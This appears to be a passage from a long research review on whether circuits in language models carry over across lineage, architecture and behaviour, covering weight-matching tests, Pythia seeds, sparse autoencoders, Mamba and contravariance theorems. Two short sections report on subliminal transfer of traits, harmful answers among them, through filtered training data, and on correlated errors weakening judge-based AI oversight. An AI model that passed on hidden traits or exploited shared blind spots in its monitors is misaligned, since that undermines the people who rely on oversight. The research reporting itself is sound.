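The next step is to find the best one-to-one pairing of B's channels with A's. Each possible pairing corresponds to a permutation matrix P, and the best one maximises c = Tr(PŨᵀ), the sum of the n entries of Ũ that the pairing selects. If B is an exact copy of A, each of B's channels matches one of A's perfectly and c equals n. If the models are unrelated, the entries of Ũ are small and no pairing gives a large sum.

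To decide whether c is too large to be a coincidence, they suppose that the models are unrelated and that Ũ is equally likely to be any rotation. For one pairing chosen in advance, the probability of a sum of at least c then falls off roughly as exp(−c²/2). But the method picks the best of n! possible pairings, so they multiply by that number as a correction, which gives

p ≤ n! · exp(−c²/2).

In related models, c tends to grow in proportion to n. The term c²/2 then grows much faster than the logarithm of n!, so the method can give extremely small probabilities.

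In one experiment, they replaced the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with 896 channels, with zeros and trained the model on about 12 billion tokens of text using a different tokeniser. After 1.64 billion tokens, c was 94.5, so c²/2 was about 4,465. This was less than the logarithm of n!, which is about 5,199 for n = 896, so the match was not significant. By the end of training, c had reached 325.9, which makes c²/2 about 53,100 and p about 10^−20,806. The method also paired all 896 channels correctly.

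The result is more surprising than it looks from the number alone, because the embeddings were new and the model could not have inherited them. They probably fell into the old arrangement because the remaining layers were inherited, and the new embeddings had to supply information in a form those layers could use. Inherited parts of a network can evidently constrain the parts that develop around them.

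Zhang and Goldstein's method classified every case correctly on LeaFBench, a benchmark for detecting whether one language model derives from another. The four methods they compared it with scored between 81.2% and 99.6%. In a further set of 25 models, their method identified all the known relationships, including two small Llama models pruned from a larger one and Qwen models upcycled from smaller ones. It found no significant link between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which come from different companies.

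The method can also match individual layers. SOLAR-10.7B was built from the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by its last 24, and Zhang and Goldstein recovered this arrangement from the weights. Mistral-7B has only 32 layers, so 16 of them appear twice in SOLAR. These pairs of layers are a good AI counterpart to serial homologues such as the fore and hind legs of a horse, and their origin is much clearer than the legs' because the duplication is on record.

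To check that they were detecting descent and not just similar training, Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models using two seeds and two datasets. Models with the same seed matched clearly even when their data differed, while models with different seeds showed no significant match even when their data were the same. However, the attention layers of models with different seeds had some similar block-like patterns. Zhang and Goldstein take this as a sign that models trained on the same data may develop similar attention features without corresponding weights. If so, two models could share a similar mechanism even when a negative result rules out common descent.

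A positive result does not establish that the common ancestor was trained, let alone that it had the mechanism in question, because models that share only their random starting weights also match. Zhang and Goldstein also acknowledge that their method cannot yet reconstruct a family tree. Given three related models, it cannot show which two are closest or what their last common ancestor was like. A researcher would still need the ancestor itself, or some record of it, to claim that a circuit is homologous.

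### Family trees from outputs

Outsiders cannot run this test on a closed model, but they can study its outputs. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) adapted a method from population genetics. Geneticists estimate how closely two populations are related by comparing how often different variants of a gene occur in each. *PhyloLM* treats a short piece of text as the gene and the tokens a model continues it with as the variants. Models that produce the same tokens at similar frequencies across many such texts count as close relatives, and a standard algorithm builds a family tree from the distances between models. Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models. The trees captured known relationships among the models, and the distances helped predict benchmark scores.

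Such trees are useful where developers have disclosed little, but they are indirect evidence of descent. A tree-building algorithm produces a tree from any table of distances, even if the models have no common ancestor. Distillation could also make a student look like its teacher's descendant. Zhang and Goldstein raise a related problem, citing evidence that models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts.

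Shared unusual outputs are better evidence of common origin than shared ordinary ones. Zhang and Goldstein describe a dispute over whether the developers of one model, Llama3-V, had copied another, MiniCPM. The evidence included the models' answers to questions about rare inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones. Few developers would train a model to read these inscriptions, so two models that can both read them are more likely to have a common source than two models that can both name the capital of France. That source could still be a dataset rather than a set of weights.

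### Signs of descent inside the network

Common origin matters little for mechanisms unless related networks work more alike than unrelated ones do. The most striking evidence that they do comes from Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*. In one experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences to remove anything other than numbers in the expected format, then fine-tuned a "student" model on what remained. When both models were GPT-4.1 nano, the rate at which the student named the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 12% to over 60%. They found similar effects for other traits, including a general tendency towards harmful answers, and for other kinds of training data, such as code.

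The trait generally did not carry over when the teacher and student had different base models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same initial weights, were an exception. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a small training step towards a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights towards the teacher in other respects too, whatever the training data are about. They also tested small networks that classify handwritten digits. A student trained to imitate its teacher's outputs unrelated to digits, on images of pure noise, learned to recognise digits, but only if it had started from the teacher's initial weights.

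These results are good evidence that descent affects how a network responds to training. The numbers contain no readable message about owls. They affect the student because its weights are arranged like the teacher's, so an adjustment that reproduces the teacher's numbers also reproduces some of the teacher's other traits. The preference for owls is not homologous, however, because the base model did not have it and the student acquired it from the teacher after the two had separated. The experiments with the digit classifier also show that a shared random starting point can be enough for this kind of transfer, without any trained ancestor.

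Earlier work had approached the question by studying paths between networks. Researchers call two trained networks with the same architecture "linearly connected" if the networks along the straight line between their weights also perform well. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, argued that networks that are not linearly connected rely on different mechanisms. They also found that ordinary fine-tuning often fails to remove a mechanism. An image classifier that had learned to rely on a misleading cue could still rely on it after further training on new data.

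That finding supports the presumption that descendants keep what they inherit, including things their developers would like to remove. The support is somewhat indirect, though, because Lubana and colleagues defined two networks' mechanisms as similar when the same changes to an input leave both networks' outputs unchanged. Two networks whose outputs don't depend on an object's colour may still have different internal parts. Independently trained networks may also fail to connect only because their neurons are in a different order, so a fair comparison must first correct for that.

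### Lineage at a larger scale

Two larger studies trace lineages across public models. They provide evidence that relatives resemble each other, although neither examined mechanisms.

Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, tried to predict a model's scores on standard tests from the results of its relatives. They used 143 models derived from Qwen 2.5-7B and kept 18 of them for testing. Averaging the scores of a model's close relatives gave predictions that correlated at 0.367 with the true results. A method that combined lineage with patterns in the models' scores reached 0.719, compared with 0.460 for a method that used general facts about each model, such as its size and type. In a wider set of 2,934 models, averaging reached 0.523, the combined method 0.579 and the method based on general facts 0.256, so lineage was more useful when the models came from many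 families.

The results also differed between abilities. Among the Qwen models, averaging over relatives worked fairly well for tests of multi-step reasoning (0.612) and specialist scientific knowledge (0.433), but badly for instruction-following (0.175). Tamura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following a great deal and leave specialised knowledge and complex reasoning closer to the parent's level. That is plausible, since much fine-tuning aims to improve instruction-following, but with only 18 test models the exact figures deserve little weight. The scores also measure only performance, so a parent and its fine-tune could get the same score by different means, or different scores using the same circuit.

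Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected information on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. Some families are large, such as that of an IBM model with 146 recorded descendants over several generations. To measure resemblance, they compared the models' documentation and metadata, such as licences, languages and tasks. They set merges aside so that each model would have only one parent.

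Models from the same family were more alike than models chosen at random. But two fine-tunes of the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than either was to the parent. Random changes would be expected to produce the opposite pattern, since the siblings would differ from each other by two sets of changes and from the parent by only one. Laufer and colleagues infer that the changes tend to go in the same direction.

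This finding concerns descriptions of models, and it may partly reflect the software that developers use, since about 30% of the documentation for derived models contains a phrase indicating that a program generated it. Still, something similar could happen with mechanisms. Developers often fine-tune different copies of a base model for similar purposes, and both copies might acquire a circuit that the base never had. The similarity would then be convergence between close relatives. Establishing homology therefore requires looking for the circuit in the base as well as in the two fine-tunes.

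### When fine-tuning changes what a model inherited

Descent guarantees that a fine-tuned model started with its ancestor's mechanism, but not that the mechanism is still there. One of Zhang and Goldstein's experiments shows that a model can pass a test of ancestry even when it can no longer do what its ancestor did. They added random noise to the embeddings of Llama-3.2-3B until the noise was as large as the original values. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 54.1% to 26.0%, which is close to guessing, while the measure of descent stayed above 99% of its maximum. Zhang and Goldstein did not alter the later layers, so the circuits there may have survived with no usable input.

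Ordinary fine-tuning is gentler than this, and early evidence suggested that it mostly preserves circuits. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. Fine-tuned versions of the model used the same circuit as the original but did the task better. Prakash and colleagues transplanted activity from the fine-tuned models into the original and found that the improvement came from parts of the existing circuit working better.

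Later results are more mixed. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, pointed out that such studies had used tasks the models could already do well. They chose mathematical tasks on which fine-tuning made a large difference and compared the circuits at several stages of training. The components stayed largely the same, but the connections between them changed significantly.

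A circuit includes its connections, so these models kept the parts but changed the mechanism. Similarly, the jaw bones that became part of the mammalian middle ear now connect to different neighbours and do a different job. Anyone who inferred their present function from their ancestry would be badly wrong. A claim that a fine-tuned model has "the same circuit" as its base may be true of the heads but not of how they work together.

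A defender of common origin can accept all this by treating inheritance as a presumption that evidence can overturn. The presumption may be stronger for some mechanisms than for others. Levy and Currie note that biologists generalise most safely about basic features, because evolution is less likely to change something that much else depends on. If the same is true of networks, an induction circuit that many later heads depend on should survive fine-tuning more often than a circuit for a narrow task. The presumption should also be weaker after extensive further training, and weakest for the abilities that the training was meant to change.

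The inference from common origin to shared mechanism is also unusually easy to test when the weights are available. Because a fine-tune keeps its base's arrangement, a researcher who has found a circuit in one can ablate the same heads in the other and compare the effects. Suppose that removing layer 3, head 1 stops the base from continuing A B C A with B but makes no difference to the fine-tune. Either the fine-tune no longer uses that head for this task, or another part can take over when the head is missing. In both cases the head is still homologous, but the researcher can no longer assume that the mechanism is the same.

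## The case for matching by architecture

Two models trained from separate random weights have no trained ancestor in common, but a shared architecture may still be a reason to expect the same circuit in both. On this view, a researcher who finds a mechanism in one transformer can expect it in another of the same design if both learned from similar data.

Architecture limits which mechanisms a model can form. A standard transformer with one attention layer cannot form the two-head induction circuit, however long it trains. Architecture also makes some computations easier to learn than others. An attention head can look back at any earlier token, so a transformer can search the text when a particular word becomes relevant. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory, so it has to compress the text before it is clear which parts will matter.

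Training favours whatever reduces prediction error, and similar data create similar opportunities to reduce it. If a design offers only one simple way to predict repeated text, training should find it from almost any random starting point. The data are essential because an induction head would not help a transformer trained on text that never repeated itself.

If this is right, models that differ only in their random seeds should have much the same mechanisms, and changing the design should often change those mechanisms. Researchers have tested both predictions.

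### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott compared seeds by looking for previous-token heads ("1-back" heads in the study) in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. There were nine seeds of each size, all trained on the same data. Trott examined each of the 36 models at 16 checkpoints, using sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words.

For a sentence of n tokens, let A_h(i, j) be the attention that head h gives to token j when the model is processing token i. The head's score is its average attention to the preceding token:

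R_h = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to i = n.

The sum starts at the second token because nothing precedes the first. Suppose a head in a four-token sentence gives the preceding token a weight of 0.9 at the second token, 0.8 at the third and 0.7 at the fourth. Its score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.8, which means that on average 80% of its attention goes to the preceding token. Trott averaged these scores over the sentences and followed the highest-scoring head in each model through training.

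These heads appeared at nearly the same time in every model, at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Trajectories had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained with different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. A single curve fitted to all 36 models, with only the training step as input, accounted for 95% of the variation.

The correlations are slightly weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that start low and climb at about the same point will correlate strongly. The shared timing is more informative, but Trott could measure it only to within a factor of about two, because the Pythia checkpoints in this period come at steps 256, 512 and 1,000.

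The heads' positions were much less consistent. They formed in different layers even among seeds of the smallest model, and across sizes they showed only some tendency to peak in the middle layers. Using a different measure of previous-token attention also changed Trott's results on position, but not those on timing.

In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and reached higher peaks. The peaks may be higher partly because larger models have more heads, and the best of many heads tends to score higher than the best of a few. Pairs of larger models also had more similar trajectories than pairs of smaller ones.

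The study measured attention patterns, not causal roles. Trott calls it a "purely behavioral assessment" of the heads and says that establishing their function would take an intervention such as ablation. A head in one seed might feed an induction head while a head with the same score in another seed does something else. The results therefore show that a recognisable kind of component develops on a similar schedule, but not that the models share a circuit.

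Other work has found similar regularities. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M, heads that may help distinguish the senses of ambiguous words arise along similar trajectories. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps tokens by how each attention head responds to them in four seeds of a small model, and describes an "astonishing degree of universality" in the large-scale structure of the maps. This is good evidence that the seeds share an overall organisation, but the maps do not show which heads in one seed correspond to which in another.

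### Neurons that recur across seeds

Models trained from different seeds resemble each other much less at the level of single neurons. Besides attention heads, each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons that process the information at each position separately. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) asked how many of these neurons have a counterpart in models with other seeds. They used five versions of GPT-2 with the same design and training data to make matches as likely as possible.

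They ran 100 million tokens through the models and recorded each neuron's activity. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated with it most strongly. Searching through tens of thousands of neurons turns up some fairly good matches by chance, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing the activity of the other model's neurons and used the result as a baseline. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5.

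Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, or a little over 1%, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 small. The universal neurons tended to match neurons at a similar depth in the other models, and they usually had a clear interpretation. One, for example, is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed up this work in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, which studied five seeds of GPT-2 small at three points in training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.7% during training, and more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold used, and there is no principled way to choose one. At the last checkpoint, the share was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6.

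Nandan and colleagues also ablated the neurons. Removing the universal ones changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing all the others, about 94% of the total, reportedly changed them very little. If this holds up, the universal neurons matter far more than their small share of the total would suggest. But it would be surprising if a model could lose so many neurons with so little effect, so the result needs replication.

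A defender of the argument from architecture can reply that individual neurons are the wrong unit to compare. Comparing them one by one would miss a match if one model represented a property of a text with a single neuron and another represented the same property with a pattern spread over fifty.

### Whether the difference lies in the model or in the tool

To get around this problem, researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are small, separate networks trained on the internal activity of a language model. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of "features", each of which is a direction in the model's activity, and reconstructs the activity at each token by adding up a few of them. Training penalises both errors in the reconstruction and the use of too many features at once. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one recognisable property, even if the model spreads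 that property over many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, which are set by a seed separate from the language model's. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much this seed matters in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed.

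The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Each feature has one set of weights that detects it and another that writes it into the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if both sets of weights led to the same partner, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M and 30% on the much larger Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was also larger.

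The language model cannot have caused any of this disagreement, because both analyses were of the same model. A researcher who compared two models this way and found that 40% of their features matched might conclude that the models were largely different, even though two analyses of a single model agree no better.

The overlap also depends on how researchers build the autoencoder. It fell as Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary and rose with longer training. Earlier studies with smaller dictionaries and another type of autoencoder had found more than 90% overlap on GPT-2. Many of the unmatched features were interpretable, so they were not simply noise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

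*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), helps to explain the disagreement. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared. Many features turned up in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, with an average reappearance rate of about 75%. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

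The unstable features more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Individually they did not recur, but as a group they covered much the same region of the model's activity in each run. Two surveyors could likewise describe the same field using different pairs of axes. So if a feature is missing from a second model, the autoencoder may only have divided a shared region differently.

Changing one thing at a time can separate the autoencoder's contribution to feature mismatch from the model's. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Universality*. They matched each feature found in Pythia-160M to the feature in a second autoencoder whose activity correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens, then averaged these correlations. The average was 0.81 when only the autoencoder's seed differed and 0.76 when the second autoencoder was trained on a Pythia with a different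 seed. Most of the shortfall from 1 was therefore present even when the language model stayed the same.

This supports the argument from architecture more strongly than the neuron counts did. But the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, and these might be expected in any two models that divide text into the same tokens. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

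### Circuits in larger and smaller models

Two models could have similar neurons and features but connect them differently. For whole circuits, the most useful comparison is between models of different sizes. Strictly, these models have different architectures, and Trott describes the four Pythia sizes that way, but they have the same kinds of component in the same arrangement.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The researchers looked for the smallest set of components and connections that retained at least 80% of the model's performance when everything outside the set received activity from a misleading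 version of the sentence.

The circuit for this task works in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. A second group uses their output to steer later attention away from that name. "Name-mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it, while "copy suppression" heads make "John" less likely.

Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model could still do the task because other heads took over that role. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the expected heads, and this dependence stayed fairly high and stable for the rest of training. The same steps appeared in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the smallest lacked one type of head that detects repetition. Larger models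 used more components for the same task.

These results suggest that models with the same design and training data develop circuits with the same organisation, but that chance determines which heads make up those circuits. As Tigges and colleagues acknowledge, the results come from easy tasks and a single family of models that share training data as well as design. More complex tasks might allow several solutions.

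Their study also found that copy suppression heads can have opposite effects on the task in two transformers, which counts against extending the conclusion to all transformers. The heads hurt performance in the model where researchers first described this circuit, because they make the correct name less likely, but they help in Pythia, where they act on the wrong name.

Comparing circuits presents a further difficulty, similar to the one with autoencoders. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for different variants of one task within a single model, found with the method that Tigges and colleagues used. A circuit found on one variant often failed to explain the model's behaviour on another, including in the task about John and Mary. When neither circuit in a pair worked on the other's variant, the typical overlap was 0.45, meaning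 that of all the connections in the two circuits, 45% were in both. Even when each circuit worked on the other's variant, the overlap was only 0.54. Incomplete overlap between two models' circuits is therefore weak evidence that the models differ, unless the overlap is clearly lower than that between circuits within each model.

### Transformers and Mamba

Comparing models with quite different architectures tests whether models need the same architecture to share a mechanism. Such comparisons are still uncommon, partly because researchers developed many of their tools for the components of transformers, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. The most studied alternative to the transformer is Mamba, a state-space model with no attention heads. Each layer keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at every token. Before the update, a "short convolution" mixes each token with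 the few tokens just before it.

Wang and colleagues compared features in Pythia with features in Mamba, which handles sequences in a completely different way. The average best correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two seeds of Pythia, so changing the architecture made little more difference than changing the seed. The Mamba model had twice as many layers, and so twice as many candidate features, which could have inflated the correlation, but they report reaching the same conclusion when they searched Pythia for matches to Mamba's features. When they compared neurons instead of features, they found almost no similarity between the two models.

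*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim than the earlier study, on weaker evidence. It reports that 99.98% of the features in a small Mamba model align with features in Pythia-70M. The researchers scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is. They counted any score above 0.35 as aligned, a threshold they took from the observed scores, and the highest score was 0.41. They acknowledge that they had no chance baseline. Without one the percentage means little, since two unrelated features that were each active on 55% of tokens would be expected to score about 0.38.

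Similar features do not guarantee similar circuits, so Wang and colleagues also looked for an induction circuit in Mamba. Patching pointed mainly to the 17th layer. In the string A B C A, the short convolution combines A and B when the model reaches C and writes the pair into the running state. This happens one position later than in a transformer. At the final A, the model uses the state to retrieve B. Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm, and they call the delay a "nuanced difference".

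In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) focus more on the differences between architectures. They trained small two-layer models of several designs to recall pairs. Given A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, for example, the model should answer 3. The transformers were almost perfect, and so was Based, a design that combines short convolutions with a simplified form of attention. The best Mamba model gave the right answer a probability of about 90%.

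To see how each design did this, they corrupted the earlier C, which made the answer wrong, and then restored the original activity at one position between the two layers. In transformers and in Based, restoring it at the 3 recovered the correct answer. The first layer had evidently stored information about C at the 3, as a previous-token head does, where the second layer could find it. In most of the Mamba models that learned the task, restoring the activity at the 3 had almost no effect, but restoring it at the final C recovered the answer completely, so the first layer had already completed the task.

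Based shows that two models can share this two-step mechanism without sharing an architecture. Conversely, Mamba models that differed only in width did not all work the same way, since in one the second layer did the retrieving. Whether Mamba's one-layer method counts as the same mechanism as a transformer's depends on how much of the internals has to match.

Still, these experiments contain the clearest evidence that design shapes mechanism, because Arora and colleagues changed the design and observed the result. When they shortened Mamba's convolution to exclude the previous token, the model failed to learn the task. They then tried a harder version in which the two members of a pair need not be adjacent. Mamba could learn this version without the convolution, but it then developed a two-layer mechanism like a transformer's.

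Labels such as "transformer" and "Mamba" are too coarse to predict a mechanism. For induction, it is more useful to know which components can carry information from one token to the next, and in which layer. For example, when Olsson and colleagues altered one-layer transformers so that their attention keys included the previous token, the models acquired in-context learning.

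## The case for matching by behaviour

Behaviour is the most widely usable of the three criteria, because researchers can compare two models' outputs without knowing where the weights came from or how the layers work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, note that measures of behaviour apply across model families and architectures, and to models that outsiders can use only through an interface.

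The argument for matching by behaviour is that different mechanisms usually give different outputs on some input. If two models agree over a wide enough range of inputs, few mechanisms could be at work in only one of them. Some researchers add that there are few ways to succeed at a hard task. How strongly either argument supports a shared mechanism depends on the kind of agreement the researcher has found.

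### Equal scores, equal errors and altered inputs

Equal scores are the weakest kind of behavioural match. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. One might fail the arithmetic questions and the other the history questions. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ sets of 20 questions that a model could fail and still score 80.

Agreement on individual errors is better evidence of a shared mechanism than agreement on correct answers. Any competent method of addition gives 62 for 27 + 35, so two models that both answer 62 may add in different ways. A model that adds digit by digit without carrying gives 52. If a second model also answers 52, and makes the same kind of mistake on other sums, it probably fails to carry too. Robert Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, so mistakes can serve as an indirect sign of mechanism.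 This inference also requires that different mechanisms rarely produce the same mistakes. Shared training data can break this condition, since two models may learn the same false claim from the same web pages.

The strongest kind of match is agreement on new or altered inputs. Two models may agree on a fixed test while relying on different cues that happen to occur together. For example, humans recognise objects mainly by their overall shape, while many image networks rely more on texture. Both will correctly label an ordinary photograph of a cat, but a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant could lead them to different answers. Altered inputs can also rule out memorised answers, as random tokens do in the test for induction heads.

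Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, cite work in which networks that predicted brain activity well for natural scenes failed on synthetic images unlike those scenes. They also cite evidence that researchers can tell systems apart much more easily with inputs chosen for that purpose. Agreement on such inputs is therefore stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than agreement on a standard test, although even models that agree on every input tested can differ internally.

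### Correcting for chance

Two accurate models will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated, because both are usually right. Geirhos and colleagues' measure, error consistency, corrects for this. It starts with the observed agreement, c_obs, which is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. The agreement expected by chance depends on their accuracies, a₁ and a₂:

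c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose again that two models each fail 20 of 100 questions. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they have 4 failures in common, at least one model fails each of 36 questions, and both answer the other 64 correctly. They agree on 64 + 4 = 68 questions, so c_obs is 0.68. This is the agreement expected from unrelated errors, so k is 0.

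If the models share 16 failures, at least one of them fails on only 24 questions, and both get the other 76 right. Then c_obs is 0.92, and k = (0.92 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.75. Both cases have the same scores, but only this one has errors that suggest the models have something in common.

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ. Goel and colleagues therefore developed a measure called CAPA. For each multiple-choice question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The sum is the probability that the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. CAPA then averages these sums across questions and corrects for chance in much the same way as error consistency does.

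Error consistency and CAPA can give very different scores. Suppose two models fail the same 20 of 100 four-option questions, always choose different wrong options, and assign probability 1 to every answer they choose. Their error consistency is 1, the maximum. Under CAPA, their observed agreement is 0.80 and their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653, which gives a score of 0.42.

### Errors in more capable models

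Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether models make more similar mistakes as they improve. They sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy on two broad sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard, then compared each model's answers with those of models from other developers in the same group. Comparing across developers reduces the influence of common descent, though developers sometimes build on one another's models.

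Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, both overall and within individual subjects. A preliminary analysis found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty did not explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A different architecture, such as Mamba, did not seem enough to make a model's errors distinctive.

Capable models may be converging on the same mechanisms, but this pattern could have other explanations. Developers train models on overlapping collections of text, and increasingly on text that other models wrote. Errors in the answer key could also contribute. A weak model fails for many reasons, while a strong model's remaining "mistakes" include more cases where the key is wrong. In those cases, any two strong models would give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong.

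In another experiment, nine models acted as judges and marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose multiple-choice errors resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Similarity in errors on one kind of test therefore predicts behaviour on another. But a judge that has learned a falsehood will accept an answer based on it, even if the two models store that falsehood by different mechanisms.

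### Contravariance

The most ambitious argument from behaviour to mechanism is what Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins called the contravariance principle in 2024. For a network of a given size, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions should be more alike. For example, a network can tell black images from white ones using any single pixel, so there is no reason to expect two networks to learn the same solution. Far fewer solutions work for recognising a thousand kinds of object in varied photographs.

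Cao and Yamins presented the principle informally. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalise a version of it as theorems, mainly to explain why networks trained on difficult tasks come to resemble brains. They consider networks in which each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

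They define two degrees of similarity between layers. Two layers are weakly aligned if a single linear formula converts the values in the first into the values in the second for every input, without losing information. They are strongly aligned if each unit in one layer has a partner in the other with the same values, up to a constant factor. Rotating a layer's activity preserves weak alignment but usually destroys strong alignment.

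Weak alignment shows that two layers carry the same information in an equally accessible form. Different parts may have computed that information, so weak alignment alone doesn't establish a shared mechanism.

Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by how many units it forces a layer to use. In a ReLU network, a unit counts as used if the task's inputs push it both above and below zero and the next layer depends on its output. Let d be the number of units in the layer, and m the smallest number of used units with which a network of that design can do the task well enough. By their first theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, at least a fraction m/d of the first network's units in the earlier layer have exact partners in the second network. If that layer has 1,000 units and the task requires 800, at least 80% of the units have exact partners.

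The proof depends on the bend that a ReLU unit puts in its output where its input crosses zero. A linear formula cannot remove a bend or shift it. If two networks had their bends in different places, no linear formula could relate their next layers.

The main theorem requires weak alignment only at the last layer being compared. If two networks of the same depth are weakly aligned there, and the earlier layers are "minimal", then those earlier layers are all strongly aligned, except in a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. The proof works backwards, and Yamins and Nayebi compare the way agreement at each layer forces agreement at the one before to a zip closing.

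If the theorem applied to two real models that produced the same outputs, every unit in one would have a counterpart in the other, and each layer would have to turn matched inputs into matched outputs, at least for the inputs the task contains. The models would then have close to the same circuits, which is a much stronger result than having similar representations.

### What the theorem requires

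A network is minimal in this sense if no unit in any layer is redundant. This rules out duplicate units, groups of units whose effects cancel out, and units that make no difference to the next layer. It also rules out most arrangements in which later layers undo what earlier ones did. A minimal network need not have the fewest possible parameters or the shortest description.

It is unclear whether large language models are minimal. Their circuits often have backups. In Pythia-160M, for example, other attention heads took over from a name-mover head. But a head that is redundant for one task may be necessary for another. Nandan and colleagues' ablation result for GPT-2 small, if it holds up, is stronger evidence against minimality, because it means that most of the model's neurons are close to redundant.

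Yamins and Nayebi expect many units to be in use, because text prediction keeps improving as models get larger, which suggests that training uses the additional capacity. They acknowledge that this needs testing, for example by removing units or retraining the network with narrower layers. They also leave open whether training tends to produce the exceptional weights that the theorem doesn't cover.

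The theorem also requires much closer agreement than equal scores. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that performance on a hard task is enough to force individual units to match, but the main theorem assumes that a single linear formula relates the two networks' final values on every input. Two models that each fail 20 questions, but different ones, would not normally satisfy this assumption. The theorem therefore supports inferences from detailed agreement across many inputs, including agreement in how strongly the models favour each answer.

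Real networks agree only approximately, and a further theorem covers this case. Let e be the size of the mismatch at the final layer, and θ the accuracy required for two units to count as a match. In an earlier layer with d units, the share of units that match is at least

1 − e² · (L₁²L₂² ⋯) / ((1 − θ)² d),

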